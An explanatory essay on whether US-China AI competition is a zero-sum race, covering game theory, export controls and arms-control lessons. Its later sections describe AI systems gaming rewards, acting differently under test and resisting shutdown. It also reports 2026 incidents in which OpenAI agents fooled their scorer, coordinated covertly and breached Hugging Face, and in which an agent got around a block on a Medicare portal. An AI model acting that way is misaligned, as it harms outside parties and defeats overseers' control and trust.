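# Can AI development avoid a zero-sum race? Including all states in AI talks, and the lessons of Cold War arms control

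## What is being asked, and the terms needed to answer it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Companies in the United States and China build most of them. Since the late 2010s, officials, executives and commentators have often described the rivalry between the two countries as a race that one will win and the other will lose. Others answer that the worst dangers of AI threaten everyone, whoever builds it first, so even bitter rivals have reason to hold back together.

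Sometimes one person says both. At a White House press conference on 20 November 2026 President Trump announced that he and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). At the same event he said "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). ("SI", for "super intelligence", is his administration's word for AI.) Whether those statements contradict each other depends on what "race" means, and the phrase "AI race" runs together three questions:

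- Are states in fact racing?
- Is the race zero-sum?
- Could talks change either of those things?

Whether countries are racing to develop AI is a separate question from whether one country's gain would be another's loss. Someone may believe that the United States and China are racing as fast as they can, and also that both would be better off if they stopped. It is also possible to doubt that China is racing at all and still think that the first country to reach some threshold of AI capability would dominate the other.

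A race is competition in which each side speeds up because it fears the other or wants to beat it. Two companies that move fast because customers pay for better products are competing, but they are racing only if each hurries partly because of the other's pace.

### What "zero-sum" means

A situation is zero-sum if one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. The two results always add up to zero, so no outcome is better for both sides than another. Poker among friends is zero-sum because money changes hands but the total stays the same.

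A game is zero-sum only if the players' scores sum to zero in every outcome, so a single exception is enough to rule it out. Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, recall a scene from the 1955 film *Rebel Without a Cause* in which two teenagers drive at a cliff and the first to swerve loses. If a win scores +1, a loss scores −1, and both drivers get zero for swerving together, each of these outcomes sums to zero. But if neither swerves, both go over the edge, and if that scores −100 each, the sum is −200. The contest is fierce and can have only one winner, but it is not zero-sum, because both drivers would prefer any other outcome to both going over the edge.

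In a strictly zero-sum contest, two rational rivals have nothing to negotiate, because any deal that improves one side's prospects worsens the other's. But if each driver puts the chance of both going over at 10 per cent, with even odds of winning or losing otherwise, each expects an average of 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−100) = −10. Tossing a coin for the title would give each an average of zero. Both would do better with the coin toss, so they have something to negotiate, even though each still wants to win. These numbers are only illustrative, and much of the dispute about AI is over how large the real ones are.

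Many people say "zero-sum" when they mean "winner takes all". A winner-takes-all contest is not zero-sum if it could also end in ruin for both sides. The winner-takes-all view of AI usually rests on the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. The analyst Paul Triolo, in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, describes a view in Washington that whoever first reaches something like artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that does most mental work at least as well as the most capable people) wins, because they will put it to strategic use.

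Superintelligence goes beyond AGI and means AI far more capable than humans at nearly all mental work. Since September 2026, the US government has also used "super intelligence" for AI in general, and the White House said Xi had agreed to the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). A US official who says "super intelligence" may therefore mean something well short of superintelligence as defined here.

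Game theorists have two standard models for rivals who could do better by cooperating. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but if both race, both end up worse off than if they had held back. In a stag hunt, each side does best to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races, so the outcome depends on trust. The name comes from Rousseau's hunters, who can catch a stag only as a group but can each catch a rabbit alone. Babic and Wong think AI is more like the stag hunt than the drive toward the cliff, partly because one country's use of a model does not use it up for others. Whether they are right depends on the payoffs.

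### Who is involved, and what can go wrong

Private companies build the systems in the AI race that governments talk about. The American companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and the Chinese company best known abroad is DeepSeek. The American firm Nvidia designs many of the most advanced chips, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, an island that Beijing claims. Any agreement between governments would therefore have to bind firms that are also competing with one another at home.

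Middle powers are states that have something the leading AI states want but do not match them at the frontier. Babic and Wong name Saudi Arabia, which has spare energy and hopes to become the third-largest AI market; France and Israel, whose firms aim at specialised applications; and India, for its engineers. Japan and the Netherlands are also middle powers, since both produce chip-making equipment. Triolo writes in The Cairo Review that American export controls drew them into the dispute against their will.

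Most of the world's states have no frontier developer. Their people buy access from foreign firms or use open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Xi has been courting these states. In Shanghai in July 2026, he warned that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices" and offered developing countries help, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Inclusion means giving states like these, and rival states, a real part in international AI talks rather than just an invitation to watch.

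Misuse is deliberate harm done with AI. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) worries about cyberattacks and mass disinformation in the near term and biological weapons somewhat later. An accident is harm that the developers or users did not intend.

Loss of control is the most serious kind of accident, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend and people can no longer correct it or switch it off. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, stress that such a system need not be hostile or conscious. It could harm people as a by-product, for instance by consuming resources they need. They cite the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face as early evidence that AI systems will knowingly break rules in pursuit of a reward, though that incident was far smaller than the scenario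 they fear.

### The security dilemma, and what talks can aim at

Rivals can end up racing even if neither wants to. A security dilemma arises when one state's efforts to make itself safer make others feel less safe, so they respond in kind. *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), an opinion piece in the Chinese state magazine *Beijing Review*, describes such a cycle in AI, in which American restrictions and the pace of American AI development push China towards self-reliance, and Chinese advances then convince Washington that it needs tighter restrictions and faster development.

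The account suits Beijing, but Werner (2024), writing from San Francisco in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, described the same loop: after the United States restricted chip exports, China restricted its own exports of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need, and announced a $47.5 billion fund for its semiconductor industry. It is harder to show how much of this was a reaction to the US controls. The fund was China's third round of such investment in a decade, so Beijing wanted its own chips before the controls began.

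Talks between rivals can have different aims. Arms control means agreed limits or rules on weapons between states that remain rivals. For AI, this might mean a cap on the computing power anyone may use to train a model. Confidence-building measures, such as hotlines and duties to give notice, lower the risk of misunderstanding without limiting what either side can do. Disarmament means giving up weapons, or a whole class of them. An agreement never to build superintelligence would come closest to that, although it would forbid something nobody yet has.

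People discussing AI agreements often switch from one of these to another, although some are far more ambitious than others. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has described a direct channel on which Washington and Beijing would alert each other to serious AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That is only a confidence-building measure. The "joint guardrails" could be nearly anything, since Trump gave no details when he announced them.

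Verification is how one party to an agreement checks that another is keeping it. Limits depend on verification because a state that keeps to a limit while its rival cheats may fall behind without knowing it. A hotline needs hardly any verification because the caller will notice if nobody answers.

### How "race" entered AI policy

Warnings about an AI race are about as old as talk of one. In 2017 Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, said that a US-China race could "create the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen", as Triolo recalls in The Cairo Review. Triolo adds that by 2025 Amodei was a staunch advocate of winning that race. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) cited work from 2018 on the risks of both the race and the race narrative, and observed that in practice a race had long since begun.

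That same year Andrew Yang, then a candidate for the Democratic presidential nomination, said in a debate that the United States was potentially losing "the AI arms race to China". Pascal and Hwang (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race*, asked what anyone was racing toward. They described machine learning as a toolbox for tasks ranging from recognising objects in images to composing symphonies, and could not see what "winning" would mean.

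These texts predate ChatGPT. Pascal and Hwang, judging the systems of 2019, expected AI to bring only incremental improvements to weapons for the foreseeable future. Their question has held up better than their forecast, and advocates of racing have since offered AGI or superintelligence as the answer.

In October 2022 the Biden administration imposed sweeping controls on exports of advanced chips to China. According to Triolo, a general concern about misuse of AI turned into a concern about China in particular around that time. Abiri dates the spread of the view that AI is a zero-sum contest and regulation a handicap to the same year. Werner traces how the leading laboratories and their investors also went from promising benefits for all of humanity to warning about an adversary developing the technology first.

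In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. In March 2025 OpenAI warned the US government of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Later that year the Trump administration included "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI Action Plan.

Several critics, including Werner and Abiri, point out that the companies stand to gain public money and lighter regulation from talk of a race. That is a reason to check the companies' claims, but they may still be right that there is a race.

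*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It finds that scholars tend to avoid calling AI competition as a whole an "arms race", because AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy. They often prefer "technology race", while accepting that this could include an arms race in military AI.

The US government says it is racing to develop AI, but the evidence that China is racing is thinner. Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not obviously talk or behave, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, though they also cite a 2025 news report that China was starting to discuss the idea. They see nothing yet like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) had already concluded in *Against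 racing to AGI* that no race to AGI was under way, but both are also Rendall's co-authors, so this is not independent support. A critic quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) goes further, saying that the real race to AGI is between mostly American companies.

Rendall and colleagues took Washington's willingness to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China as a sign that the United States was not consistently racing. But on 16 November 2026, a month after their paper, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Four days later Trump said that he wanted China to get only "older chips". The United States now looks more like it is racing than it did in October. Outsiders mostly have to guess what Chinese leaders intend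 in private.

### Where the two sides part

People who see frontier AI as a contest to win and people who see it as a shared danger disagree on four main points.

1. **What racing pays.** They differ on how much the winner would gain, how long a lead would last, and how likely the race is to ruin winner and loser alike.
2. **Who has to be at the table.** Trump describes the United States and China as the only leading players, which suggests a deal for two. Advocates of inclusion reply that misuse and accidents can begin in any country.
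3. **What Cold War arms control teaches.** Washington and Moscow managed to restrain themselves while remaining enemies. But warheads belonged to governments, whereas AI is software, hard to detect, and largely in private hands.
4. **Whether anyone could check an agreement.** Even if the technical means exist, each government would have to let a rival, or an inspector whom the rival trusts, look closely at its most valuable industry.

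## The case for treating frontier AI as a contest to be won

People who want the United States to win the AI contest give four different reasons, often together. These reasons can support conflicting policies. Someone who expects the first country with superintelligence to dominate the rest has no reason to slow down, but those who want a lead to allow time for safety must at some point be willing to slow down and let that lead shrink.

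### Getting there first may settle everything

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this argument in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that once AI systems can do AI research, they will build better systems that do it even faster, so progress that would take people a decade could take a year or less. The country where this happens could then use the results in weapons, cyberattacks and industry before anyone else had comparable technology. He thought a lead of a year or two might matter as much as the American-led coalition's edge over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War.

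A decisive strategic advantage requires a lead that grows. Leads in technology usually shrink, because copying is easier than inventing. But if AI speeds up AI research, the country slightly ahead also improves slightly faster. Amodei used similar reasoning in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in early 2025, when he argued that denying China chips could leave the United States and its allies as the only holders of the most powerful systems, at least for a while.

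With a prize that large, almost any public expense looks justified, which is why the US-China commission called for a programme like the Manhattan Project. Senior officials now talk in the same terms. Trump was saying "whoever wins AI wins" in September 2026, according to a Reuters report cited in *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026). *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, quotes Bessent as saying of a Chinese lead that "nothing else would matter".

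The first half of the argument looks stronger than it did in 2024. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI increasingly helps build its own successors. He runs a company that sells such systems, so he has reason to make them sound impressive, but he concluded that his own industry should slow down.

The claim that better AI would lead to domination is much weaker. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot just stop while China continues, but asks how a marginal advantage in a frontier model becomes military dominance, and why energy, manufacturing, minerals and alliances should count for so little. The political scientist James Fearon makes a more specific objection in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND collection by Kreps,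 Brundage and colleagues (2025). He argues that AGI would give no state a reliable way to destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in a single strike, nor a perfect defence against them. Nobody could test such an attack in real conditions beforehand, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or find other ways to deliver them. Even a state with an enormous economic and conventional military lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer.

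If Fearon is right, the winner would gain a lot but fall well short of domination, at least over China. Leaders might not believe him, though. In the same collection, Karl Mueller argues that a state might attack because it fears, rightly or not, that its rival will soon be able to launch a disarming strike. A convincing bid for decisive advantage could therefore be dangerous even if it had no chance of succeeding. The argument for trying to win the race also assumes that the winner would control what it had built.

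### A lead as time to be careful

Amodei wants a lead for nearly the opposite purpose. In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, he said that a country two years ahead can spend six months on safety and still be eighteen months ahead. If the two sides are level, neither can take those six months without falling behind. On this view, export controls that lengthen a country's lead also give it more time to be cautious.

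His September 2026 essay proposes to spend some of the budget. He wants companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have, but he does not want to halt training or technical progress. The 2023 calls for a pause made little sense to him because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He thinks researchers can learn this from today's models, so an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

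The plan has three steps. First, outside evaluators get the same kind of access as employees, which Anthropic has committed to on its own. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as possible. The New Indian Express describes four levels in this last step, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

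Amodei argued that no slowdown should let China overtake the United States and its allies, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He backed restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, stronger protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation (training one model on another's outputs). Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) repeated both points, writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" and that the United States should seek to coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

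A lead over China does not give an American company a lead over its American competitors. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic can safely use up six months of the national lead if the other is only a few weeks behind. Amodei's second step is meant to solve this, but he concedes that some of the coordination would be legally difficult and need government support. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that a company that races to the frontier to set a good example also induces others to race. Amodei partly accepts this, writing that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

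The New Indian Express objects that the plan requires the United States to slow down while widening its lead. That is possible if China slows down more, but it gives Beijing little reason to help. The newspaper counts three paragraphs about chips in the September essay and one sentence about sharing incident data with China. The argument depends on whether the lead is big enough to allow a slowdown, and whether anyone would in fact use it that way.

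### A rival that would not keep its side

Another argument concerns who the rival is. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that democracies must lead in AI because whoever leads will shape its rules and norms. It also warned that governments will soon be able to use AI to repress citizens on an unprecedented scale.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) extend this argument to international agreements in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, a paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, a US think tank. They argue that American courts and agencies would enforce a treaty against American companies, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies ignored it. They compare this with Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet conduct under nuclear agreements. Because China is behind in the most capable models and the hardware to run them, they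 add, a rule that slowed everyone would help it catch up. The paper proposes that the United States instead deny China chips, software, cloud computing and talent, and develop its own AI "as quickly as possible".

*ai and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, counters that authoritarian rule at home does not by itself make a state a threat to others. That is true, but Dodge and Hochberg also point to conduct abroad. They cite Anthropic's disclosure that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool against about thirty targets. Anthropic said the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and roughly four intrusions succeeded. (Dodge and Hochberg note that Claude wrote most of the part of their paper where this appears.) The case is good evidence of hostile intent but poor evidence that a lead protects anyone, because the attackers used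 an American model.

Dodge and Hochberg also expect China to join an agreement only if its leaders see a comparative advantage in it. That would rule out an agreement only if the contest were zero-sum. Their remedy is also in tension with their claim that computing time is not "amenable to inspections or ceilings", because the controls they recommend on cloud access need a ceiling and someone to check it. Suppliers outside China are easier to check than laboratories inside it, but the difference is smaller than the paper implies.

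### Getting through the uncertain years faster

Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of the RAND collection, defends developing AGI quickly, but she does not want one country to dominate. She thinks the period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous, because governments know that something powerful is coming but cannot tell how close their rivals are to it, so they assume the worst. Getting through this period quickly would give them fewer chances to miscalculate.

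She argues that AGI itself could then help. A government might use it to simulate the effects of a blockade or a round of sanctions, and learn that a rival would see a defensive move as an attack. If rivals ran similar simulations with shared protocols, their forecasts might converge even where their aims differed.

Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away and that governments can see roughly how far others have progressed, for instance from published evaluations and the size of computing facilities. Miles Brundage, who writes the opposing chapter, expects computers to do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. On his timetable, there is little waiting time left to shorten. He also argues that competition already leads companies to cut corners, allowing days or weeks for external safety tests when they once held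 models back for months.

Racing may also destroy the openness on which Kreps's argument depends. She acknowledges that a state which reveals its progress could lose out to one that hides it. Her historical example also fits her argument poorly. She attributes the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962 to uncertainty, but they all came after the first atomic bomb, so the arrival of the technology did not end the uncertainty.

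### The American position in November 2026

At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and said the United States would not allow it, according to Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). He called AI "almost completely good" but said it has some bad elements that need careful management.

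A day later, Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He saw no conflict between that competition and an understanding with Beijing on keeping humans involved in military decisions.

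A lead in AI can provide some defence. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Mythos Preview, had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser. The company gave selected defenders access first. As Dodge and Hochberg remark, this only delayed the offensive capability, but a delay of some months is valuable to people who have to repair software, provided they use the time to do it.

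Washington is also organising partners. On 15 November the United States and nine other countries, including India, Japan and Singapore, signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technology and supply chains, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. A day later the Commerce Department named Singapore as one of five countries that would need licences for advanced chips because of the risk of diversion.

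### China's competitive case

Chinese leaders present their ambitions as an alternative to American dominance. In his July speech in Shanghai, Xi also said that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", and at the BRICS summit in New Delhi he proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform, according to The Daily Jagran. These would give developing countries a substitute for expensive or proprietary Western systems. At the 2025 APEC summit he had promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, which Chinese officials suggested could be based in Shanghai. Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* connects Beijing's use of DeepSeek's cheaper models with a push for "algorithmic sovereignty".

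China's strategy is a bid for users, independence and influence over the rules. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* calls it "fast follow", meaning that China spends about ten years catching up in chips, accepts that its models will lag in the meantime, and tries to win by putting AI into robots, drones and factories sooner. If that is right, the two countries are partly competing at different things, and an American lead in models would not determine whether China's strategy succeeds.

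Beijing dismisses the argument that a lead over China would make AI safer. According to the commentator Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Global Times described Amodei's September proposal as an attempt to curb China's development and preserve American hegemony. The newspaper is a state outlet and would probably have said so anyway. Still, a plan that requires China to stay behind is hard to present to China as a plan for everyone's safety.

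### How large the lead is

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories are about six to seven months behind American ones, and would be about 13 to 14 months behind if they didn't benefit from following them. They distil American models, adopt methods that others have already proved, and buy similar training material more cheaply. They may also gain from espionage.

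Those figures are rough, and nobody can observe the second, 13 to 14 months, directly. But it is consistent with an estimate made another way in Astral Codex Ten, which credits the United States with ten times China's computing power and reckons this advantage is worth one to two years. Following the leader appears to cut the gap by about half.

The American lead is far smaller than the two years in Amodei's example, so a six-month delay in releasing new models would use up nearly all of it if China kept going at the same speed. But China would probably slow down, because its companies would lose about six months of new American models to learn from. ChinaTalk expects the true gap to hold or even widen in that case.

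Cutting the computing power that American companies may use would be riskier. Each step up in capability takes several times more computing than the last, so a large cut in computing power causes a smaller loss of capability. If a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years, halving American computing power would shorten the lead by about 0.3 of that (the base-10 logarithm of 2), or roughly four to seven months. According to ChinaTalk, such limits would use up a chunk of the lead but probably not all of it. At the upper end of the rough estimate above, though, the United States would lose its whole lead unless Chinese progress slowed too.

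The gap also limits how long safeguards can contain a dangerous capability. Many Chinese developers release open-weight models, and users can remove the safeguards from a model they run themselves. If the best Chinese models are released this way, a dangerous capability that an American company keeps behind safeguards may be available to anyone about half a year later, and faster development would bring that date forward.

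### What chip controls have and have not done

The American lead is clearest in computing power. Anthropic attributes this lead partly to export controls. Testifying to the US Senate for the company, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and gains from such controls, but Astral Codex Ten's tenfold figure also suggests a clear American lead.

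The controls have had gaps from the start. A year after the first rules of October 2022, the Commerce Department changed how it measured chips, extended licensing to 43 countries to stop shipments through third parties, and blacklisted 13 more entities, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). Chinese firms could still rent chips abroad that they could not buy. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that Malaysia had added around three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, about as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He said much of it served ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

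The rule of 16 November 2026 targets this rental market. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will give Chinese-headquartered companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). That equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online shops and social media.

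The rule's effect will depend on enforcement. Officials will review applications case by case, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), so they could reject nearly all of them or approve a steady flow. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), notes that the Commerce Department had previously advised that its rules didn't cover renting out computing power, and had backed a bill that would let it regulate such rentals. Those earlier positions may help anyone who challenges the rule in court. WilmerHale also sees signs of a split within the government, since the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the drafting.

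Bessent said on 20 November that there had been a "paucity of orders" from China for the H200, the most advanced chip it can buy under licence, as it tries to build its own supply. He thought Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind. If so, China is accepting slower progress now to become independent later, and the controls will no longer constrain it if it succeeds.

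## The case for treating frontier AI as a shared danger

The first country to build superintelligence would benefit only if it could control the system. This point is central to "AI Is Not an Arms Race", a May 2023 essay in Time by Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about what they expect. She wrote that one side can in theory always get ahead and win an ordinary arms race, but the winner of a race to build AI may be the AI itself. She compared the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could reach the riches by walking carefully, but one person sprints because he thinks someone else might, and he expects to sprint more carefully than they would.

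People are racing to develop AI, but Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that this doesn't show that racing is good for them. She imagines several cities, each hauling a wooden horse through its own gates before its enemies can do the same. Nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or enemy soldiers, so a city shouldn't take other cities' hauling as a good reason to join in. Still, people who want to race worry about being the city without a horse if a neighbour's turns out to hold treasure. Whether a city should join depends a lot on how likely the horses are to hold soldiers.

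### Why a race could hurt its winner

Rendall and colleagues gave the argument a fuller form in October 2026. They write mainly about American interests, and their reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. AGI may arrive within decades or sooner, and superintelligence could follow quickly.
2. Some people believe that the first country to get there could dominate the rest. That belief could start a race even if it is false.
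3. A race has at most one winner, and it might not be the United States.
4. Racing makes war more likely, including nuclear war.
5. Racing also makes it more likely that whoever gets there first loses control of the AI.
6. Loss of control would harm the winner as much as the losers, so even a country sure of winning has a reason not to race.

The risk of losing the race is the weakest part of the case against racing, because a country that stays out can also fall behind. This risk counts against racing only if China is not yet racing and American racing would lead it to start. Rendall and colleagues think it might.

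They also argue that military AI shortens the time for decisions in a crisis, and that a government that fears being too slow might let a machine decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating part of that decision. Several nuclear powers have promised not to let a machine decide, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that every one would keep its promise, especially a weaker state that was losing ground. Governments also cannot count AI as they count missiles, so two rivals could both enter a war expecting to win.

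They are less sure that a state would attack just to stop a rival's AI programme. Leaders tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and bombing the data centres of a nuclear-armed state is extremely dangerous. Leaders might reconsider if one side's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. Triolo writes in The Cairo Review that Beijing might move against Taiwan, when it otherwise would not, if it believed that American companies were close to AGI using chips made there.

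Humans could lose control of AI systems without anyone intending it. Developers train these systems using rewards that only approximate what they want, and capable systems often earn the rewards in other ways. Training also does not show developers why a system behaves as it does. Many different goals can produce the same good behaviour in training and then lead to different behaviour afterwards. Testing is of limited help because frontier models can often detect when they are being tested and sometimes act differently.

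A system much more capable than people would have reason to gather resources and prevent a shutdown, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and harder to reach once the system is switched off. It might copy itself elsewhere, for example, or persuade someone to leave it running. Rendall and colleagues claim that a race makes all this more likely and that nobody could undo it afterwards, but they do not claim that any of it is certain.

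Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI*, add that control of the AI would not end the danger. For the sake of argument they grant most of what advocates of racing believe, including that AGI is feasible soon and would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage. They then list five ways it could still lead to a catastrophe on the scale of 100 million deaths:

- AI systems with the wrong goals take over.
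- Whoever controls the AI uses it to dominate and abuse everyone else.
- A rival starts a war to prevent that.
- Rapid disruptions pile up until societies break down.
- People gradually hand power to AI systems because those who don't cannot compete.

Technical work on giving AI the right goals removes only the first of these risks. Suppose, for illustration, that each had a 5 per cent chance of happening and that they were independent. The chance of at least one happening would be about 23 per cent, and eliminating the first would lower it only to about 19 per cent. The real figures are unknown and the risks may not be independent, but a government that expects one technical breakthrough to make winning the race safe is overlooking most of the risks.

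### How rivalry cuts into safety work

To explain how racing could make loss of control more likely, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Each developer has a safety range, which is the most capable AI it could handle safely, and a capability frontier, which is the most capable AI it has built. The developer is safe as long as its safety range stays ahead of its capability frontier. Safety research extends the range, ordinary AI research pushes the frontier forward, and testing shows where both are.

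If tests show that the frontier is about to move past the safety range, the developer has to hold back. A developer determined to race will release a model even after learning that it is unsafe, so testing loses much of its value.

Racing also gives safety researchers less time to study each generation of models. If it doubles the speed of development, a model that would have led the field for twelve months leads it for six, and researchers have half as long to study and use it before a more dangerous one replaces it. This partly answers the argument that safety researchers need more capable models to work on, since they would get those models sooner but have less time with each. More money and staff could make up some of the difference, though a company under pressure has reason to put them into capabilities first.

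National laws have a similar problem. A law can bind every company in a country, but no authority can bind both the United States and China, so each government may fear that its own rules will handicap its companies. Rendall and colleagues also describe a "unilateralist's curse", in which many developers judge separately whether a system is safe to build and the least cautious one decides for everybody. They cite a 2020 study that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of those programmes, however, were far from the frontier.

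The last part of the mechanism is secrecy. Companies that fear being copied publish less, which makes joint safety research harder and leaves legislators and the public with less information. A company in a close race also has a reason to keep quiet about its accidents.

### Is competition with China to blame?

The mechanism applies to any rivals, and most of the evidence for it comes from competition between companies. Brundage complains that firms hurrying to release products now allow only days or weeks for outside tests. *Against racing to AGI* cites reports that OpenAI broke its promise to give 20 per cent of its computing power to a team working on how to control superintelligence. OpenAI disbanded that team in 2024. Commercial pressure is enough to explain both cases.

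For China, the clearest evidence is political. Rendall and colleagues list the Trump administration among the critics of regulation who warn about falling behind competitors, and OpenAI has used the race with China to argue against rules on copyrighted material. These examples show that competition with China is a useful argument against regulation, but not that the rules would have passed without it, since companies in many industries oppose costly rules whether or not they have a foreign rival.

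Triolo goes further and argues that American policy towards China has blocked an international system for AI safety, because no global rules can work without China. But he describes real progress in a British-led network of AI safety institutes in the 18 months after it began in 2023, even though the export controls were already in force. He also attended a meeting in Paris in February 2025 at which China presented its own AI safety institute.

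There is better evidence that rivalry delays agreements. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, recalls that the United States and China took more than a year to agree on a simple statement that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser at the time, attributes the delay to Chinese suspicion of American risk-reduction proposals and to Beijing's reluctance to break with Russia, which had opposed similar language.

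A direct test would compare how carefully American companies tested their models before and after a Chinese competitor caught up, for example around DeepSeek's releases in late 2024 and early 2025. Neither paper attempts this. For now there is decent evidence that competition between companies reduces safety work, but much weaker evidence that competition with China does. An agreement with Beijing would therefore leave much of the pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic in place, while American law could relieve some of it without Beijing's help.

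### The accidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents, which carry out computer tasks on their own, on cybersecurity problems, including roughly 200 that were impossible to solve. The company had tried to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*. The attack grew out of their attempts to fool the program scoring them.

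OpenAI invited outside investigators, including staff of the research organisation METR. The investigators had so much material to review that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part. They did not notice the model lying to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026).

A month before the attack, on 18 June, another OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal that held statistics from Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The agent was researching spending on medicine, and when the portal blocked its access to some information, it found a way around the block and opened non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

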